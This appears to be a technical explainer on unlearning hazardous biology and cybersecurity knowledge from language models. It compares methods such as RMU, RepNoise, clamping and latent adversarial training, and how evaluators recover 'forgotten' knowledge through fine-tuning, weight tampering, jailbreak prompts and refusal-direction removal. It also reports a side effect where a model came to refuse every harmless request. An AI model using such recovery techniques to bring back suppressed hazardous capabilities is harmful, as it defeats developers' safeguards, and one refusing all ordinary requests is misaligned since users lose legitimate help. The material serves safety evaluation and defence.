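$$\text{ReLU}\!\left( \frac{z \cdot z_0}{\|z\|\,\|z_0\|} \right)$$

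The ReLU function turns negative numbers into zero, so the loss reaches zero once the new activation is perpendicular to the original. If the original is $(3, 4)$, an activation of $(4, -3)$ has zero loss, because $3 \times 4 - 4 \times 3 = 0$. The developer has no target length to tune. Zou and colleagues argue that a random target is neither necessary nor optimal, since the aim is to make the activation as useless as possible to the process that produces the harmful answer.

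They report that RMU's loss failed to converge in their setting, but this may have more to do with the target's strength than its direction. They describe the target as a vector of length 1, and they trained at layers 10 and 20. RMU fails on Zephyr-7B when the target is shorter than the activations. They also tried drawing a new random vector at each step, which worked if its entries were all positive and failed if they were centred on zero. This fits the algebra above, since only the all-positive vectors have a common average direction for training to follow.

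Rerouting cut the rate at which Llama-3-8B complied with harmful requests from 38.1% to 3.8%, averaged over direct requests and nine kinds of attack. The model's score on MT-Bench, a conversation test, fell only from 8.05 to 8.00. Schwinn (2024), in *Revisiting the Robust Alignment of Circuit Breakers*, later broke the defence every time by making a few simple changes to one of the attacks. We can't use either set of results to rank rerouting against RMU, because both concern harmful answers rather than WMDP. The experiments also don't isolate the effect of direction, since the activations often grew much longer even though the loss ignores length.

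A perpendicular activation can still contain everything the original did. Turning every activation by 90 degrees would bring the rerouting loss to zero without destroying any information. *Representation noising*, or RepNoise, tries to remove the information itself. Rosati, Wehner and colleagues (2024), in *Representation Noising*, train on three terms, with weights $a$ and $b$:

$$\ell_{\text{harmless}} \;+\; a\,\text{KL}\big(p(z \mid x)\,\|\,\mathcal{N}(0, I)\big) \;-\; b\,\ell_{\text{harmful}}$$

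The first term is the ordinary next-token prediction loss on harmless text, and the last is the same loss on harmful text. The last term is subtracted, so training worsens the model's predictions on harmful text. The middle term measures how far the activations on a harmful text $x$ are from random noise. If the activations had the same noise distribution for every text, they would contain no information about the text. In practice, Rosati and colleagues use a substitute for this measure that is easier to estimate, and apply it layer by layer through the network.

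They then attacked Llama-2-7B-chat by fine-tuning it on 10,000 harmful questions and answers. At the highest learning rate they tried, its harmfulness, as scored by a classifier, rose from 0.05 to 0.73. With RepNoise it reached only 0.12, but without the noise term it reached 0.77, so the protection depended on the noise. However, a model with random weights scored 0.82 after the same fine-tuning, although it had no knowledge to recover. The classifier evidently gives high scores to text that sounds harmful, so the result is weak evidence about whether RepNoise would keep WMDP knowledge from returning. A survey, *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (2026), also relays the criticism that tests may overstate how well such durable defences work.

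### Moving only some features

RMU's target covers every entry of an activation, including those that harmless text relies on. Chen, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Feature-Selective Representation Misdirection for Machine Unlearning*, propose *SRMU*, which pushes hardest on the entries most typical of the forget set:

$$\left\| z - c\,(V \odot I) \right\|^2$$

$V$ is a random list of $+1$s and $-1$s, $I$ gives each entry an importance between 0 and 1, and $\odot$ multiplies the two lists entry by entry. In the version that worked best, an entry's importance is proportional to $\log(1 + v_f / v_r)$, where $v_f$ and $v_r$ are its average values on the forget and retain sets.

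Suppose an activation has three entries, with averages of $(4, 1, 1)$ on the forget set and $(1, 1, 4)$ on the retain set. The entries' importances are about 1, 0.43 and 0.14. With $c = 10$ and signs of $+$, $-$ and $+$, the target is $(10, -4.3, 1.4)$. As written, the formula gives an unimportant entry a target close to zero rather than its original value, so training still disturbs that entry on hazardous text.

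Chen and colleagues tested SRMU on Zephyr-7B with two kinds of retain text, Wikitext and text from the same field as the forget set.

| Retain text | Method | WMDP biology | WMDP cybersecurity | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| – | Original model | 64.7% | 44.8% | 58.5% |
| Wikitext | RMU | 28.8% | 28.0% | 56.9% |
| Wikitext | Adaptive RMU | 25.3% | 26.7% | 55.0% |
| Wikitext | SRMU | 28.5% | 25.8% | 57.1% |
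| Same field | RMU | 48.5% | 41.1% | 51.9% |
| Same field | Adaptive RMU | 49.3% | 37.7% | 51.2% |
| Same field | SRMU | 38.3% | 37.1% | 52.5% |

With Wikitext, SRMU did two points better than RMU in cybersecurity and almost no better elsewhere. With same-field text, it lowered biology accuracy by ten points more than RMU did, but that accuracy stayed well above chance and MMLU fell by six points. It therefore did worse on every measure than plain RMU with Wikitext. The reason to use same-field text would be to protect neighbouring subjects such as introductory virology, and an overall MMLU score can't show whether it did.

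The importance map seems to account for most of SRMU's benefit. When Chen and colleagues removed it, MMLU fell to 51.7%. When they kept it but replaced the signs with random numbers between 0 and 1, as in RMU, MMLU was 56.7% and average WMDP accuracy was 27.6%, close to the full method. Making every sign positive reduced WMDP accuracy to 24.3%, about chance, but it also reduced MMLU to 28.8%, so the model had lost much of its general knowledge too.

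Another way to pick out features is with a *sparse autoencoder*, a separate network that rewrites an activation as a much longer list of numbers, most of them near zero. Many of these numbers correspond to recognisable concepts. In *Don't Forget It! Conditional Sparse Autoencoder Clamping Works for Unlearning*, Khoriaty, Shportko and colleagues (2025) looked for features that were often active on hazardous biology text and almost never on safe biology text. Their simpler method *clamps* any of these features that exceeds a small threshold while the model runs, replacing its value with a large negative number. A second method uses the same trigger to clamp a single feature associated with refusal.

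On the small model Gemma-2-2B, RMU lowered accuracy on WMDP biology from 58.6% to 31.5%, the simpler clamp lowered it to 29.9%, and the refusal clamp to 27.2%. The clamps also lowered accuracy on 725 MMLU questions from four subjects, from 57.1% to 55.2% with the simpler clamp and 53.5% with the refusal clamp, while the RMU model scored 58.3%. With so few questions, differences of two or three points could be chance. The clamps' clearer advantage is that a developer can inspect which concepts trigger the intervention, provided someone has already trained and labelled a sparse autoencoder for the model.

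### Redirecting activations while the model runs

Clamping changes activations as the model runs and leaves its weights as they were. Turani, Parraga and colleagues (2026), in *Inference-Time Machine Unlearning via Gated Activation Redirection*, take the same approach without a sparse autoencoder. Their system, GUARD-IT, first sorts the forget set into clusters of similar text and records the average activation for each cluster. When a user sends a question, a small separate language model compares it with the clusters. If nothing is similar enough, the main model runs normally. If there is a match, GUARD-IT changes the activation $h$ at one layer to

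$$h' = (h - a\,v)\,\frac{\|h\|}{\|h - a\,v\|}.$$

The vector $v$ points toward the matching clusters, minus whatever they share with the retain set, and $a$ sets the strength of the subtraction. The fraction rescales the result to the original length of $h$. If $h = (3, 4)$ and $a\,v = (3, 0)$, the subtraction gives $(0, 4)$, and rescaling to length 5 gives $(0, 5)$.

On Zephyr-7B, GUARD-IT lowered accuracy on WMDP cybersecurity from 43.1% to 26.5% and on MMLU from 58.9% to 58.1%. Turani and colleagues report 28.2% and 57.5%, respectively, for RMU. GUARD-IT never increases an activation's length, so the later layers can be disrupted without very large activations.

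The gate makes this selective. When Dang and colleagues added a vector to a model's activations on every prompt, its WMDP and MMLU scores either both held steady or both fell. RMU has to train its detector of hazardous text into the weights, while GUARD-IT keeps its detector outside them, so any question the detector misses reaches the original model. In a test on fictional authors, the gate caught 86% of questions about the forgotten material, but 74% when Turani and colleagues wrapped the questions in standard jailbreak prompts.

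Someone who holds the weights can run the model without the gate and the stored vectors, because both are separate from it. The same is true of clamping. Turani et al. and Khoriaty et al. both say their methods suit only models whose weights stay private.

### Side effects of the direction

If almost any direction can lower WMDP scores, a developer might pick one that represents a concept. Dang and colleagues tested this by training a simple classifier to distinguish, for example, the activations for true answers from those for false ones. They used the direction that separated the two as the offset in the RSV formula, in place of $\epsilon$, and trained the model to unlearn biology and cybersecurity as usual.

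The models forgot the hazardous material, and the behavior linked to the chosen direction also changed. With the truth direction, Zephyr-7B's accuracy on a multiple-choice test of truthfulness rose from 39.0% to 44.9%, whereas a random direction gave 38.4%. With a direction for positive sentiment, the share of negative reviews that Zephyr-7B correctly labelled negative fell from 82.5% to 43.9%. A refusal direction raised the share of harmless test requests that Llama-3-8B refused from 3.8% to 100%. Removing the refusal component from hazardous activations, instead of adding to it, cut the share of harmful requests the model refused from 98.1% to 1.9%.

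The models' answers to film reviews and harmless requests changed, even though these had little to do with viruses or hacking. This is probably because the retain set was Wikitext, which does little to keep activations unchanged on instructions or film reviews. The usual benchmarks can miss this damage. The Llama model that refused everything scored 62.5% on MMLU, against 62.7% for the one unlearned with a random direction, because MMLU scores depend only on which answer letter the model ranks highest.

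Random directions usually had small effects, but one made Mistral-7B answer neither "positive" nor "negative" for 93% of positive reviews. Dang and colleagues prove that a random direction is almost certainly close to perpendicular to any given concept. Their proof assumes the direction is drawn uniformly from the whole space, so it doesn't cover RMU's vector, whose entries are all positive.

### Choices and checks

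A developer should first decide who will hold the weights, because that rules out some methods. For the other choices, the developer can start from settings that have worked on small models and check the result after each choice.

| Choice | Reasonable starting point | What to check |
|---|---|---|
| Method | Clamping or redirection only if the weights stay private | Disguised questions that might pass the gate; retraining attacks if others can fine-tune the model |
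| Layer | About a quarter of the way up | Length of the original activations there, which the target should exceed |
| Strength | The smallest value that brings WMDP close to chance | MMLU, samples of ordinary conversation, and harmless questions containing a word from the forget set |
| Direction | One random vector, fixed throughout training | Truthfulness, sentiment, and refusal of harmless requests |
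| Retain text | Wikitext | Scores in neighbouring subjects, such as virology |

The developer has to repeat these checks for each new model, because the standard settings can leave most of the knowledge in place (as on Qwen and Olmo), and a variant that works on one model can severely damage another (as on Mistral and Llama).

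## Testing the erasure by retraining the model

MMLU scores, sample conversations and harmless questions about viruses show a developer much of what unlearning has damaged, but they can't show that the hazardous knowledge is gone. RMU changes weights in only three of Zephyr-7B's 32 layers, and the rest of the network may still store that knowledge.

Ideally, evaluators would compare the unlearned model with one trained from scratch on the same data without the hazardous text, and unlearning would count as successful if nobody could tell the two apart. Ataee and Triantafillou note that older work on unlearning often used this standard, but that retraining is generally infeasible for modern language models. Evaluators instead try to bring the knowledge back, usually with a little fine-tuning, and measure how much the model's score rises.

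If the knowledge returns after retraining that could not have taught it, then it was in the weights all along. If it doesn't return, the evaluator knows only that this particular attack failed.

### Running the test fairly

Before attacking, the evaluator sets the same limit on training for every unlearning method. This limit strongly affects the results. Deeb and Roger allowed several passes through 628 questions, and a Llama 3 model unlearned with RMU regained nearly all of its accuracy on the forgotten facts. Che, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*, allowed at most 16 weight updates, and a similar model regained about 70% of what RMU had removed.

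Within that budget, the evaluator varies the training data and settings, since a defence can block one attack but fail against a similar one. For example, Rosati and colleagues built RepNoise to withstand retraining. After searching through more settings for RepNoise than for other methods, Deeb and Roger got the treated model's accuracy as high as fine-tuning could bring the original model's.

Some of the retraining data should be unrelated to the forgotten subject. If training on Wikipedia articles about football restores a model's knowledge of virology, that knowledge must still have been in the model, because the articles couldn't have taught it.

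The attack should also be tailored to the unlearning method. According to the survey *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026), no standard benchmark yet tests unlearned models against an attacker who has the weights and adapts to the method used. Łucki, Wei and colleagues (2024) adapted their attacks in *An Adversarial Perspective on Machine Unlearning for AI Safety* and concluded that current unlearning mostly obscures hazardous knowledge rather than erasing it.

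The evaluator then keeps the highest score that any attack reaches. Because the scores are noisy, picking the highest makes even a model with none of the knowledge appear to have a little. Deeb and Roger tried six learning rates and tested the model after each of six passes through the data, which gave them 36 scores to choose from. If 36 models guessed independently at 157 four-choice questions, the highest score would average about 32%, compared with 25% for a single model. The real effect is probably somewhat smaller, because scores from the same training run tend to move together.

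Repeating each attack with several random seeds reduces the problem. A seed sets the chance elements of training, such as the order of the examples. The evaluator averages the results over seeds before choosing the best attack, so one lucky run can't determine the outcome. Deeb and Roger ran each attack with two different sets of test questions, and their results were still uncertain by up to 5.5 points either way.

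Two other models should go through the same fine-tuning as controls. One is the original model, because practice with the question format can raise a score without adding or recovering any knowledge. The LessWrong post *probing knowledge recovery in unlearned models* describes this kind of comparison for fine-tuning on unrelated data. The other control is a model that never had the knowledge, which shows how much the fine-tuning taught. Here is how the comparison might come out, with invented figures:

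| Model | Before fine-tuning | After fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 60% | 62% |
| Unlearned | 28% | 58% |
| Never had the knowledge | 25% | 31% |

After fine-tuning, the original model scores 31 points higher than the model that never had the knowledge, and the unlearned model scores 27 points higher. About 87% of the knowledge therefore survived unlearning in a form that fine-tuning could recover. A model that never had the knowledge is hard to obtain for a real subject, because a developer would have to keep that subject out of pretraining, so researchers who want this control usually use invented facts.

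### Could the retraining have taught the facts?

Fine-tuning on virology papers teaches any model some virology, so a higher score may come from new learning rather than recovered knowledge. In *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive* (2025), Feng, Xu and colleagues found that both fine-tuning and prompt attacks put new information into an unlearned model, and they argue that a test should add as little as possible.

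Deeb and Roger avoid this problem by testing the model on facts that the attacker never had. They collect facts that can't be inferred from one another and randomly divide them into two groups, $T$ and $V$. The unlearning has to remove both groups. The attacker then fine-tunes only on $T$, and the evaluator measures accuracy only on $V$. Learning the year of the first Moon landing doesn't help anyone work out when the *Titanic* sank, so if training on $T$ brings back facts in $V$, the model must still have stored them.

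Written out, an unlearning procedure $U$ applied to the weights $\theta$ gets the score

$$\max_{\text{attack}} \; \mathbb{E}_{T,V}\Big[\text{Accuracy}_V\big(\text{attack}_T(U(\theta))\big)\Big],$$

which is the accuracy on $V$ after the most successful attack using $T$, averaged over ways of dividing the facts. Lower is better.

Deeb and Roger built four collections of this kind. Three contain facts the model had learned in pretraining: the years of major twentieth-century events, MMLU questions grouped into subjects with little in common, and a version of WMDP with less overlap between questions. The fourth pairs made-up names with random birth years, which they taught to the model. They used plain sentences for the unlearning and multiple-choice questions for the attack and the test, so a method could not succeed just by disrupting one format.

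They tested three methods: RMU, training on wrong answers, and *gradient difference*, which makes the forget text less probable while keeping the retain text probable. They set the strength of each method so that accuracy on retained questions fell by no more than 5%.

On the facts from pretraining, the unlearned models recovered at least 88% of the accuracy that the original model had after the same fine-tuning. Guessing inflates this ratio, but most of the knowledge had survived even after correcting for it. For example, if the original model scored 60%, an unlearned model that recovered 88% of that score would have kept 79% of the original's accuracy above chance.

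On the historical events, Deeb and Roger strengthened RMU until accuracy on the retained questions dropped to 25%, but retraining still recovered the forgotten years. The need to preserve other knowledge was evidently not the only reason the methods failed.

The results were different for the random birthdays. Retraining recovered them after RMU, but the other two methods kept the recovery rate below 35%, compared with at least 25% from guessing alone. Facts added by fine-tuning may be stored less robustly than facts from pretraining, which would make them easier to remove. Many unlearning benchmarks begin by teaching a model invented facts, so their results may overstate how well the methods work.

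The birthdays also allowed a control that real subjects lack. When Deeb and Roger ran the attack on a model that had never seen any of the birthdays, its best score was 31.2%. That is about what the best of many guesses would score, so learning some birthdays had taught the model little or nothing about the rest. The birthdays are therefore the cleanest evidence against RMU, even though they are artificial. *Collapse of Irrelevant Representations (CIR)* (2025), a later paper on unlearning, treats the recovery of facts after retraining on other, independent facts as definitive proof that unlearning had not removed them. This seems right for the random birthdays, and very likely right for the other collections, whose facts might still share a little information.

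A low score on $V$ would prove much less, because if a method hid each fact in a different part of the network, retraining on $T$ might not recover $V$. To test this, Deeb and Roger built a model that had to hide birthdays selectively. They taught it the birthdays by training only the lower half of its layers, then ran the unlearning on only the upper half, so the facts had to remain in the lower half. They also required the model to keep other birthdays of the same kind. Accuracy on the hidden birthdays dropped from 98% to 35%, and retraining on some of them brought accuracy on the others back to 83%. The test can therefore undo fairly selective hiding, at least in this artificial case. It is less useful for skills such as programming, which nobody can divide into independent facts.

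The objection is weaker for a developer deciding whether to publish a model's weights. An attacker who has good training text will use it, so the developer needs to know how dangerous the model could become, wherever the knowledge comes from. OpenAI tested this by fine-tuning gpt-oss for biology and cybersecurity before releasing it. Che and colleagues point out that Meta's reported safety testing of Llama 2 and Llama 3 did not include attacks on the weights.

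### How little retraining it takes

Che and colleagues tested eight unlearning methods against the same eleven attacks. They used each method to remove hazardous biology knowledge from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, saved eight versions of the model at different points in training, and added a public model from Tamirisa and colleagues, for 65 models in all. Five attacks changed only the prompt, two disturbed the model's activations, and four changed its weights by fine-tuning them or deleting some of them.

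The table covers six of the methods and shows the best version of each. Rerouting is Zou and colleagues' method, ELM (Erasure of Language Memory) is another unlearning method, and TAR trains a model against simulated fine-tuning attacks. The gap closed is the figure for the most successful attack on the activations or weights.

| Method | WMDP biology | After best prompt attack | After best tampering attack | Gap closed | MMLU | MT-Bench |
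|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 70% | 75% | 71% | – | 64% | 7.8 |
| Gradient difference | 25% | 27% | 67% | 93% | 52% | 1.3 |
| RMU | 26% | 34% | 57% | 70% | 59% | 6.8 |
| RepNoise | 29% | 30% | 65% | 88% | 59% | 7.1 |
| ELM | 24% | 38% | 71% | 102% | 59% | 7.6 |
| Rerouting | 26% | 28% | 66% | 91% | 61% | 7.6 |
| TAR | 28% | 29% | 36% | 19% | 54% | 1.2 |

Every method that left the model able to hold a conversation lost most of its effect. For six of the eight methods, a single update to the weights raised accuracy by more than 25 points. Scores from before the attack did not predict durability well. Rerouting had the best balance of forgetting and general ability, yet tampering closed 91% of its gap. RMU was somewhat more durable, but accuracy still rose by 31 points.

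New learning is unlikely to explain much of the rise. Part of the fine-tuning in these attacks used biology papers, which could have taught the model some biology, but a few updates are very little training, and the results agree with Deeb and Roger's results on held-out facts.

Fine-tuning tests are useful even to a company that keeps its weights private. Nobody can try every prompt, so a search for jailbreaks may miss one that works. For 64 of the 65 models, the better of two fine-tuning attacks recovered at least as much as the best of five prompt attacks. The UK AI Security Institute then tried a prompt attack that the defences' developers had not seen, and fine-tuning did at least as well on 60 of the 65. An evaluator can therefore use fine-tuning to get a cautious estimate of what prompts might extract. However, all 65 models came from the same eight-billion-parameter original, and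 others may behave differently.

### Recovering knowledge with prompts alone

Prompts can also bring out supposedly forgotten facts. Gupta, Surisetty and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Truly Forget?*, taught a small Llama model facts about 200 invented authors, then used four methods, including RMU, to make it forget two of those authors. Microsoft Research presented the study on 30 November in *Forgotten, or just hidden?* (2026).

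A second language model turned the 40 questions about the forgotten authors into prompts in eight styles, such as role-play, and reworded any that failed. A third model scored each answer from 0 to 1 by how much of the right answer it revealed, and any score above 0.2 counted as a leak. Averaged over the eight styles, the four unlearning methods had leak rates between 72.8% and 84.3%, with RMU the highest, compared with 87.5% for the model without unlearning. The other three methods had scored above 0.9 out of 1 on a standard measure of forgetting that uses ordinary questions.

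These figures probably overstate how much the models remembered. The judge counted one answer as a complete leak for saying that Basil Mahfouz Al-Kuwaiti came from Kuwait City, which anyone could guess from the name. Gupta and colleagues compared their results with the model before unlearning, but a comparison with a model that had never read about the authors would have shown how many of the leaks were guesses. The judge was also unreliable. A person who checked ten of its verdicts agreed with seven, and in two of the other three the judge had accepted a plausible but wrong answer.

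On WMDP, prompts have generally recovered less knowledge from RMU models. Che and colleagues' best prompt attack raised the RMU model's score only from 26% to 34%. Jang, Hossain and colleagues (2025), in *Prompt Attacks Reveal Superficial Knowledge Removal in Unlearning Methods*, tested eight methods and also found that RMU and TAR resisted prompt attacks, while ELM remained vulnerable to some. Question format may explain part of the difference. WMDP consists entirely of multiple-choice questions, and in the Microsoft study, multiple-choice prompts had the lowest leak rates for all four methods, between 45% and 70%. A model might fail to pick the right letter but still state the fact in a sentence.

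*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) provides more direct evidence of this. Shone and Dunlap examined public models that had gone through unlearning for cybersecurity, and compared the probabilities each model assigned to the full text of the possible answers, ignoring the answer letters. According to a Spanish-language news report, Infobae's *Anthropic halló que 14 de 23 modelos de IA conservan conocimiento* (2026), in 14 of the 23 models the right answer still ranked first on most of the questions that the original model had answered correctly.

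This measurement needs no retraining or elaborate prompt, so the objection about teaching does not apply. Shone and Dunlap also recovered lost answers in some of the models by restoring a small group of altered neurons, while restoring randomly chosen neurons did almost nothing. They did not test whether any of these models could help someone carry out a cyberattack.

### When a failed attack means a broken model

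A relearning attack can fail because unlearning has damaged the model too badly for a short retraining to repair. Ataee and Triantafillou show how easily an evaluator could mistake this failure for robustness. They ran the same attack on eleven versions of Llama-3.1-8B, each unlearned with a different method, and measured how many points of WMDP accuracy each version regained. They also measured how far unlearning had shifted each version's sensitivity to its weights on generic text, which should hardly change.

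| Version of the model | Shift on generic text | Accuracy regained |
|---|---|---|
| Barely changed by unlearning (three methods) | under 1% | −0.2 to 0.6 points |
| RMU | 0.24% | 27.4 points |
| Adaptive RMU | 0.50% | 30.2 points |
| Wrecked by unlearning (three methods) | 11.4% to 15.3% | 0 to 1.2 points |

RMU and Adaptive RMU look like the worst methods in the table when judged by accuracy regained. The wrecked models look excellent by this measure, and so do the models that had forgotten nothing, since they had nothing to regain.

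The attack seems to have undone RMU completely. Two of the wrecked models had fallen to chance, losing about 55% of the original accuracy, so the original model must have scored about 56%. RMU had cut that score by 48%, or roughly 27 points, and Adaptive RMU had cut it by 54%, or roughly 30 points. The attack restored almost exactly those amounts.

To identify wrecked models, Ataee and Triantafillou divide the shift on generic text by the larger of the shifts on the forget set and on adjacent text from the same field:

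$$\rho = \frac{\Delta_{\text{generic}}}{\max(\Delta_{\text{forget}},\, \Delta_{\text{adjacent}})}$$

For RMU the ratio is $0.24 / 7.05$, or about 0.03. For gradient ascent, which trains the model to predict the forget set badly, it is $15.26 / 6.86$, or about 2.2. They class a model as wrecked if the ratio is at least 0.75 and the shift on generic text is above 1%. They based the cutoff on a gap in their own results, so another group of models may need a different one. Measuring accuracy on general MMLU questions is simpler and would have caught the same cases here, because the wrecked models had also lost much of that accuracy.

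A collapsed model can also seem to resist prompt attacks. In *Stress Testing Unlearning Algorithms*, Diamant, Glazer and Fetaya (2026) unlearned biology from Llama-3-8B with five methods, then attacked the resulting models with several kinds of jailbreak and helpful context. RMU seemed by far the most robust, as the best attack raised its score only from 25% to 28%. But RMU had also lowered the model's MMLU score from 60% to 40%, and its accuracy on safe questions from topics close to the hazardous ones from 100% to 26%. When they used RMU to unlearn cybersecurity from Llama-3-8B, the model scored 23% on MMLU, which is no better than guessing.

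RMU did much less general damage to Zephyr-7B, whose MMLU score stayed at 58%, yet the best attack reached only 36% on biology. Some of RMU's resistance to these attacks therefore seems real. Accuracy on safe questions from neighbouring topics still fell from 98% to 47%. A language model wrote those questions, and a human expert checked only the ones on cybersecurity, so the results on the biology ones are less certain.

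Damage does not always prevent relearning, however. The RMU model that Deeb and Roger had pushed down to 25% on retained questions still regained its forgotten facts. In Che and colleagues' results, gradient difference and TAR left the model about equally bad at conversation, with MMLU scores only two points apart. Yet tampering brought the gradient difference model back to 67% on WMDP and the TAR model only to 36%. Che and colleagues call TAR's robustness unremarkable because the model's general ability was so poor, but the comparison suggests that lost fluency alone can't explain that robustness.

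An evaluator could also fine-tune both the damaged model and the original on a harmless subject that is new to both. If the damaged model learns it as quickly as the original does, general damage is a poor explanation for its failure to relearn the hazardous subject. If it learns much more slowly, its low score after an attack is weak evidence that the hazardous knowledge was erased.

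## Training against disturbed activations: latent adversarial training

Developers can use a relearning attack to check whether knowledge has survived unlearning, but only after the unlearning is finished. They could instead attack the model throughout training and teach it to withstand each attack. This is called *adversarial training*, and researchers first developed it to protect image classifiers from subtly altered pictures.

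Adversarial training needs strong attacks that can be found fast enough to use one at every training step. Searching for prompts is slow because a program can only replace one whole token with another and test the result. *Latent adversarial training* (LAT) instead adds a vector directly to the model's activations, and a program can adjust that vector gradually in the direction that helps the attack most. *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs* (Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues, 2024) compared the two approaches for teaching a chat model to refuse harmful requests. Compared with ordinary refusal training, training against searched-for prompts took about 6,600 times as much computing, and a method that included LAT took nine times as much.

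Researchers hope that LAT also protects against attacks nobody has thought of. Any prompt that recovers unlearned knowledge must do so by changing the activations, so a model whose unlearning holds under every disturbance to its activations should resist all such prompts.

### An attack inside the training loop

LAT splits the model at some layer into $f$, the layers up to that point, and $g$, the layers above it. Training consists of two nested problems.

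The inner problem is the attack. For a passage from the forget set with tokens $x_1, x_2, \dots$, a program looks for the disturbance $\delta$ that best helps the model predict the passage:

$$\delta^* = \arg\min_{\|\delta\|_2 \le \epsilon} \; -\sum_j \log P\big(x_j \mid g(f(x_{<j}) + \delta)\big)$$

Here $x_{<j}$ is the tokens before $x_j$, and the sum is the ordinary prediction loss. The condition under "min" is the norm bound, which limits the length of $\delta$ (the square root of the sum of its squared entries) to a number $\epsilon$ that the developer chooses. Without the bound, the program could overwrite the activations entirely and make the model produce almost anything, whether or not the model had the knowledge.

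The outer problem is the defence. With $\delta^*$ in place, training changes the weights $\theta$ of both $f$ and $g$ to make the passage unlikely again:

$$\min_\theta \; -\sum_j \log\Big(1 - P\big(x_j \mid g(f(x_{<j}) + \delta^*)\big)\Big) + \mathcal{L}_{\text{retain}}$$

The retain loss is computed on ordinary text with no disturbance added. After each weight update, the program takes new passages and searches for new disturbances, because the old ones were found for the previous weights.

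Sheshadri and colleagues used this outer loss to add LAT to gradient ascent (GA). Plain gradient ascent can keep making the forget set less likely indefinitely, because its loss has no lower bound. With $\log(1-P)$, the loss is 0.69 when a token's probability is 50% and 0.01 when it is 1%, so making an unlikely token even less likely barely reduces the loss.

The program solves the inner problem by *projected gradient descent*. It moves $\delta$ a step in the direction that lowers the attack's loss fastest, shortens $\delta$ to the permitted length if it is now too long, and repeats this a few times.

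Suppose that activations have two entries, $a_1$ and $a_2$, and that the upper layers give a forgotten word the log-odds

$$3a_1 + 4a_2 - 12.$$

At the activation $(1, 1)$ the log-odds are $-5$, so the word has a probability of 0.7% and seems forgotten. The bound on the length of $\delta$ is 1. The log-odds rise fastest in the direction $(3, 4)$, and a step that way might take $\delta$ to $(0.9, 1.2)$, which has length 1.5. The program scales this back to $(0.6, 0.8)$, which has length 1. The disturbed activation is then $(1.6, 1.8)$, where the log-odds are 0 and the word has a probability of 50%.

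The outer update has to reduce that 50% probability. It can do this by lowering the constant from $-12$ to $-17$, which makes the word's probability 0.7% under the attack and about one in 22,000 without it. It can also shrink the 3 and the 4, which link this activation to the word. Shrinking them would remove some of the knowledge, whereas lowering the constant only suppresses it further, but both changes can reduce the loss equally.

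### Targeted and untargeted attacks

Early versions of LAT used an *untargeted* attack, which pushes the model away from the behaviour the developer wants. Sheshadri and colleagues use a *targeted* one, which pushes it toward a particular behaviour the developer doesn't want. If $y$ is the desired output, $\tilde{y}$ the undesired one and $\mathcal{L}$ the prediction loss, the two searches are

$$\max_\delta \mathcal{L}\big(g(f(x)+\delta),\, y\big) \qquad \text{and} \qquad \min_\delta \mathcal{L}\big(g(f(x)+\delta),\, \tilde{y}\big).$$

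For example, a chat model should refuse to explain how to build a bomb. An untargeted attack succeeds if the model says anything other than a refusal, including nonsense, whereas a targeted attack succeeds only if the model starts to explain.

In RMU, an untargeted attack could succeed by moving the activation away from its target in any direction. Most directions would not restore any virology knowledge, so training against them would teach the model little about suppressing it. The targeted attack instead perturbs the activation to make the model produce the hazardous text.

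On Llama-3-8B, Sheshadri and colleagues found that untargeted LAT protected refusals about as well as targeted LAT did against some jailbreaks, but much worse against others, including those that supply the opening words of the model's answer. Untargeted LAT also did less damage to general ability. They did not run the same comparison for unlearning.

### Adding LAT to RMU

To build RMU-LAT, Sheshadri and colleagues left RMU's target and retain loss as they were and disturbed the activations only on the forget set. If $z(t, \delta)$ is the activation of token $t$ at the RMU layer after the program has added $\delta$ one layer below, the loss is

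$$\mathbb{E}_{t \in \text{forget}}\,\big\| z(t, \delta^*) - c\,u \big\|^2 \;+\; \alpha\,\mathbb{E}_{t \in \text{retain}}\,\big\| z(t, 0) - z_{\text{frozen}}(t) \big\|^2.$$

In RMU-LAT, the attack searches for a disturbance that makes the model predict the hazardous text, while the defence only trains the model to bring the activation back to $c\,u$. Each step of the search uses the model's predictions, so it has to run the whole network. This makes RMU-LAT considerably slower than RMU, which can ignore every layer above the one it scrambles.

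Sheshadri and colleagues used Zephyr-7B with the forget sets from Li and colleagues, and the same strength that had worked for plain RMU, $c = 6.5$. They report that LAT can be hard to configure and that a few choices had a large influence.

For refusals and similar tasks, disturbing several layers at once usually worked better than disturbing one, and the researchers settled on four layers spread evenly through the network. With RMU, disturbing the layer just before the one being scrambled worked best. In Zephyr-7B, that was layer 6. Disturbing one layer lower made the attack so strong that RMU could not unlearn unless the researchers reduced the bound on the disturbance.

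They therefore had to choose the bound and the layer together, and they searched for a suitable bound in every experiment. The right shape for the bound is also uncertain, because a limit on length is the same in every direction, while activations naturally vary far more in some directions than in others. In an experiment on forgetting Harry Potter, they rescaled the directions to allow for this and also trained a smaller set of added weights. The model forgot less but kept more of its general ability, and it isn't clear which of the two changes was responsible.

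The choice of dataset also mattered, as did mixing in ordinary training. They alternated the gradient-ascent version of LAT with fine-tuning on Alpaca, a collection of instructions and answers, without disturbing the activations, and this kept training stable. For refusals on Llama-3-8B, they instead penalised the model for drifting from its original predictions on harmless conversations, and found that this generally preserved ability better.

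### Retraining on two examples

Sheshadri and colleagues then tested how well the forgetting lasted. They picked two passages at random from the forget set and trained the unlearned model on them 20 times. They measured WMDP accuracy after 5, 10 and 20 repetitions and kept the highest score. A model can learn very little from two passages, so nearly all of the improvement must come from knowledge it had before unlearning.

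Accuracy rose by an average of 15.7 points. The attack closed 74.7% of the gap between the unlearned model and the original for the methods without LAT, and 59.9% for the methods with it. These averages are the main evidence that LAT makes unlearning more durable, but that evidence looks weaker when the averages are broken down.

| Method | Subject | Before attack | After attack | Points regained | Gap closed |
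|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GA | Biology | 37.4% | 63.0% | 25.6 | 102% |
| GA-LAT | Biology | 26.9% | 55.4% | 28.5 | 80% |
| RMU | Cybersecurity | 28.4% | 35.0% | 6.6 | 45% |
| RMU-LAT | Cybersecurity | 24.4% | 31.0% | 6.6 | 35% |

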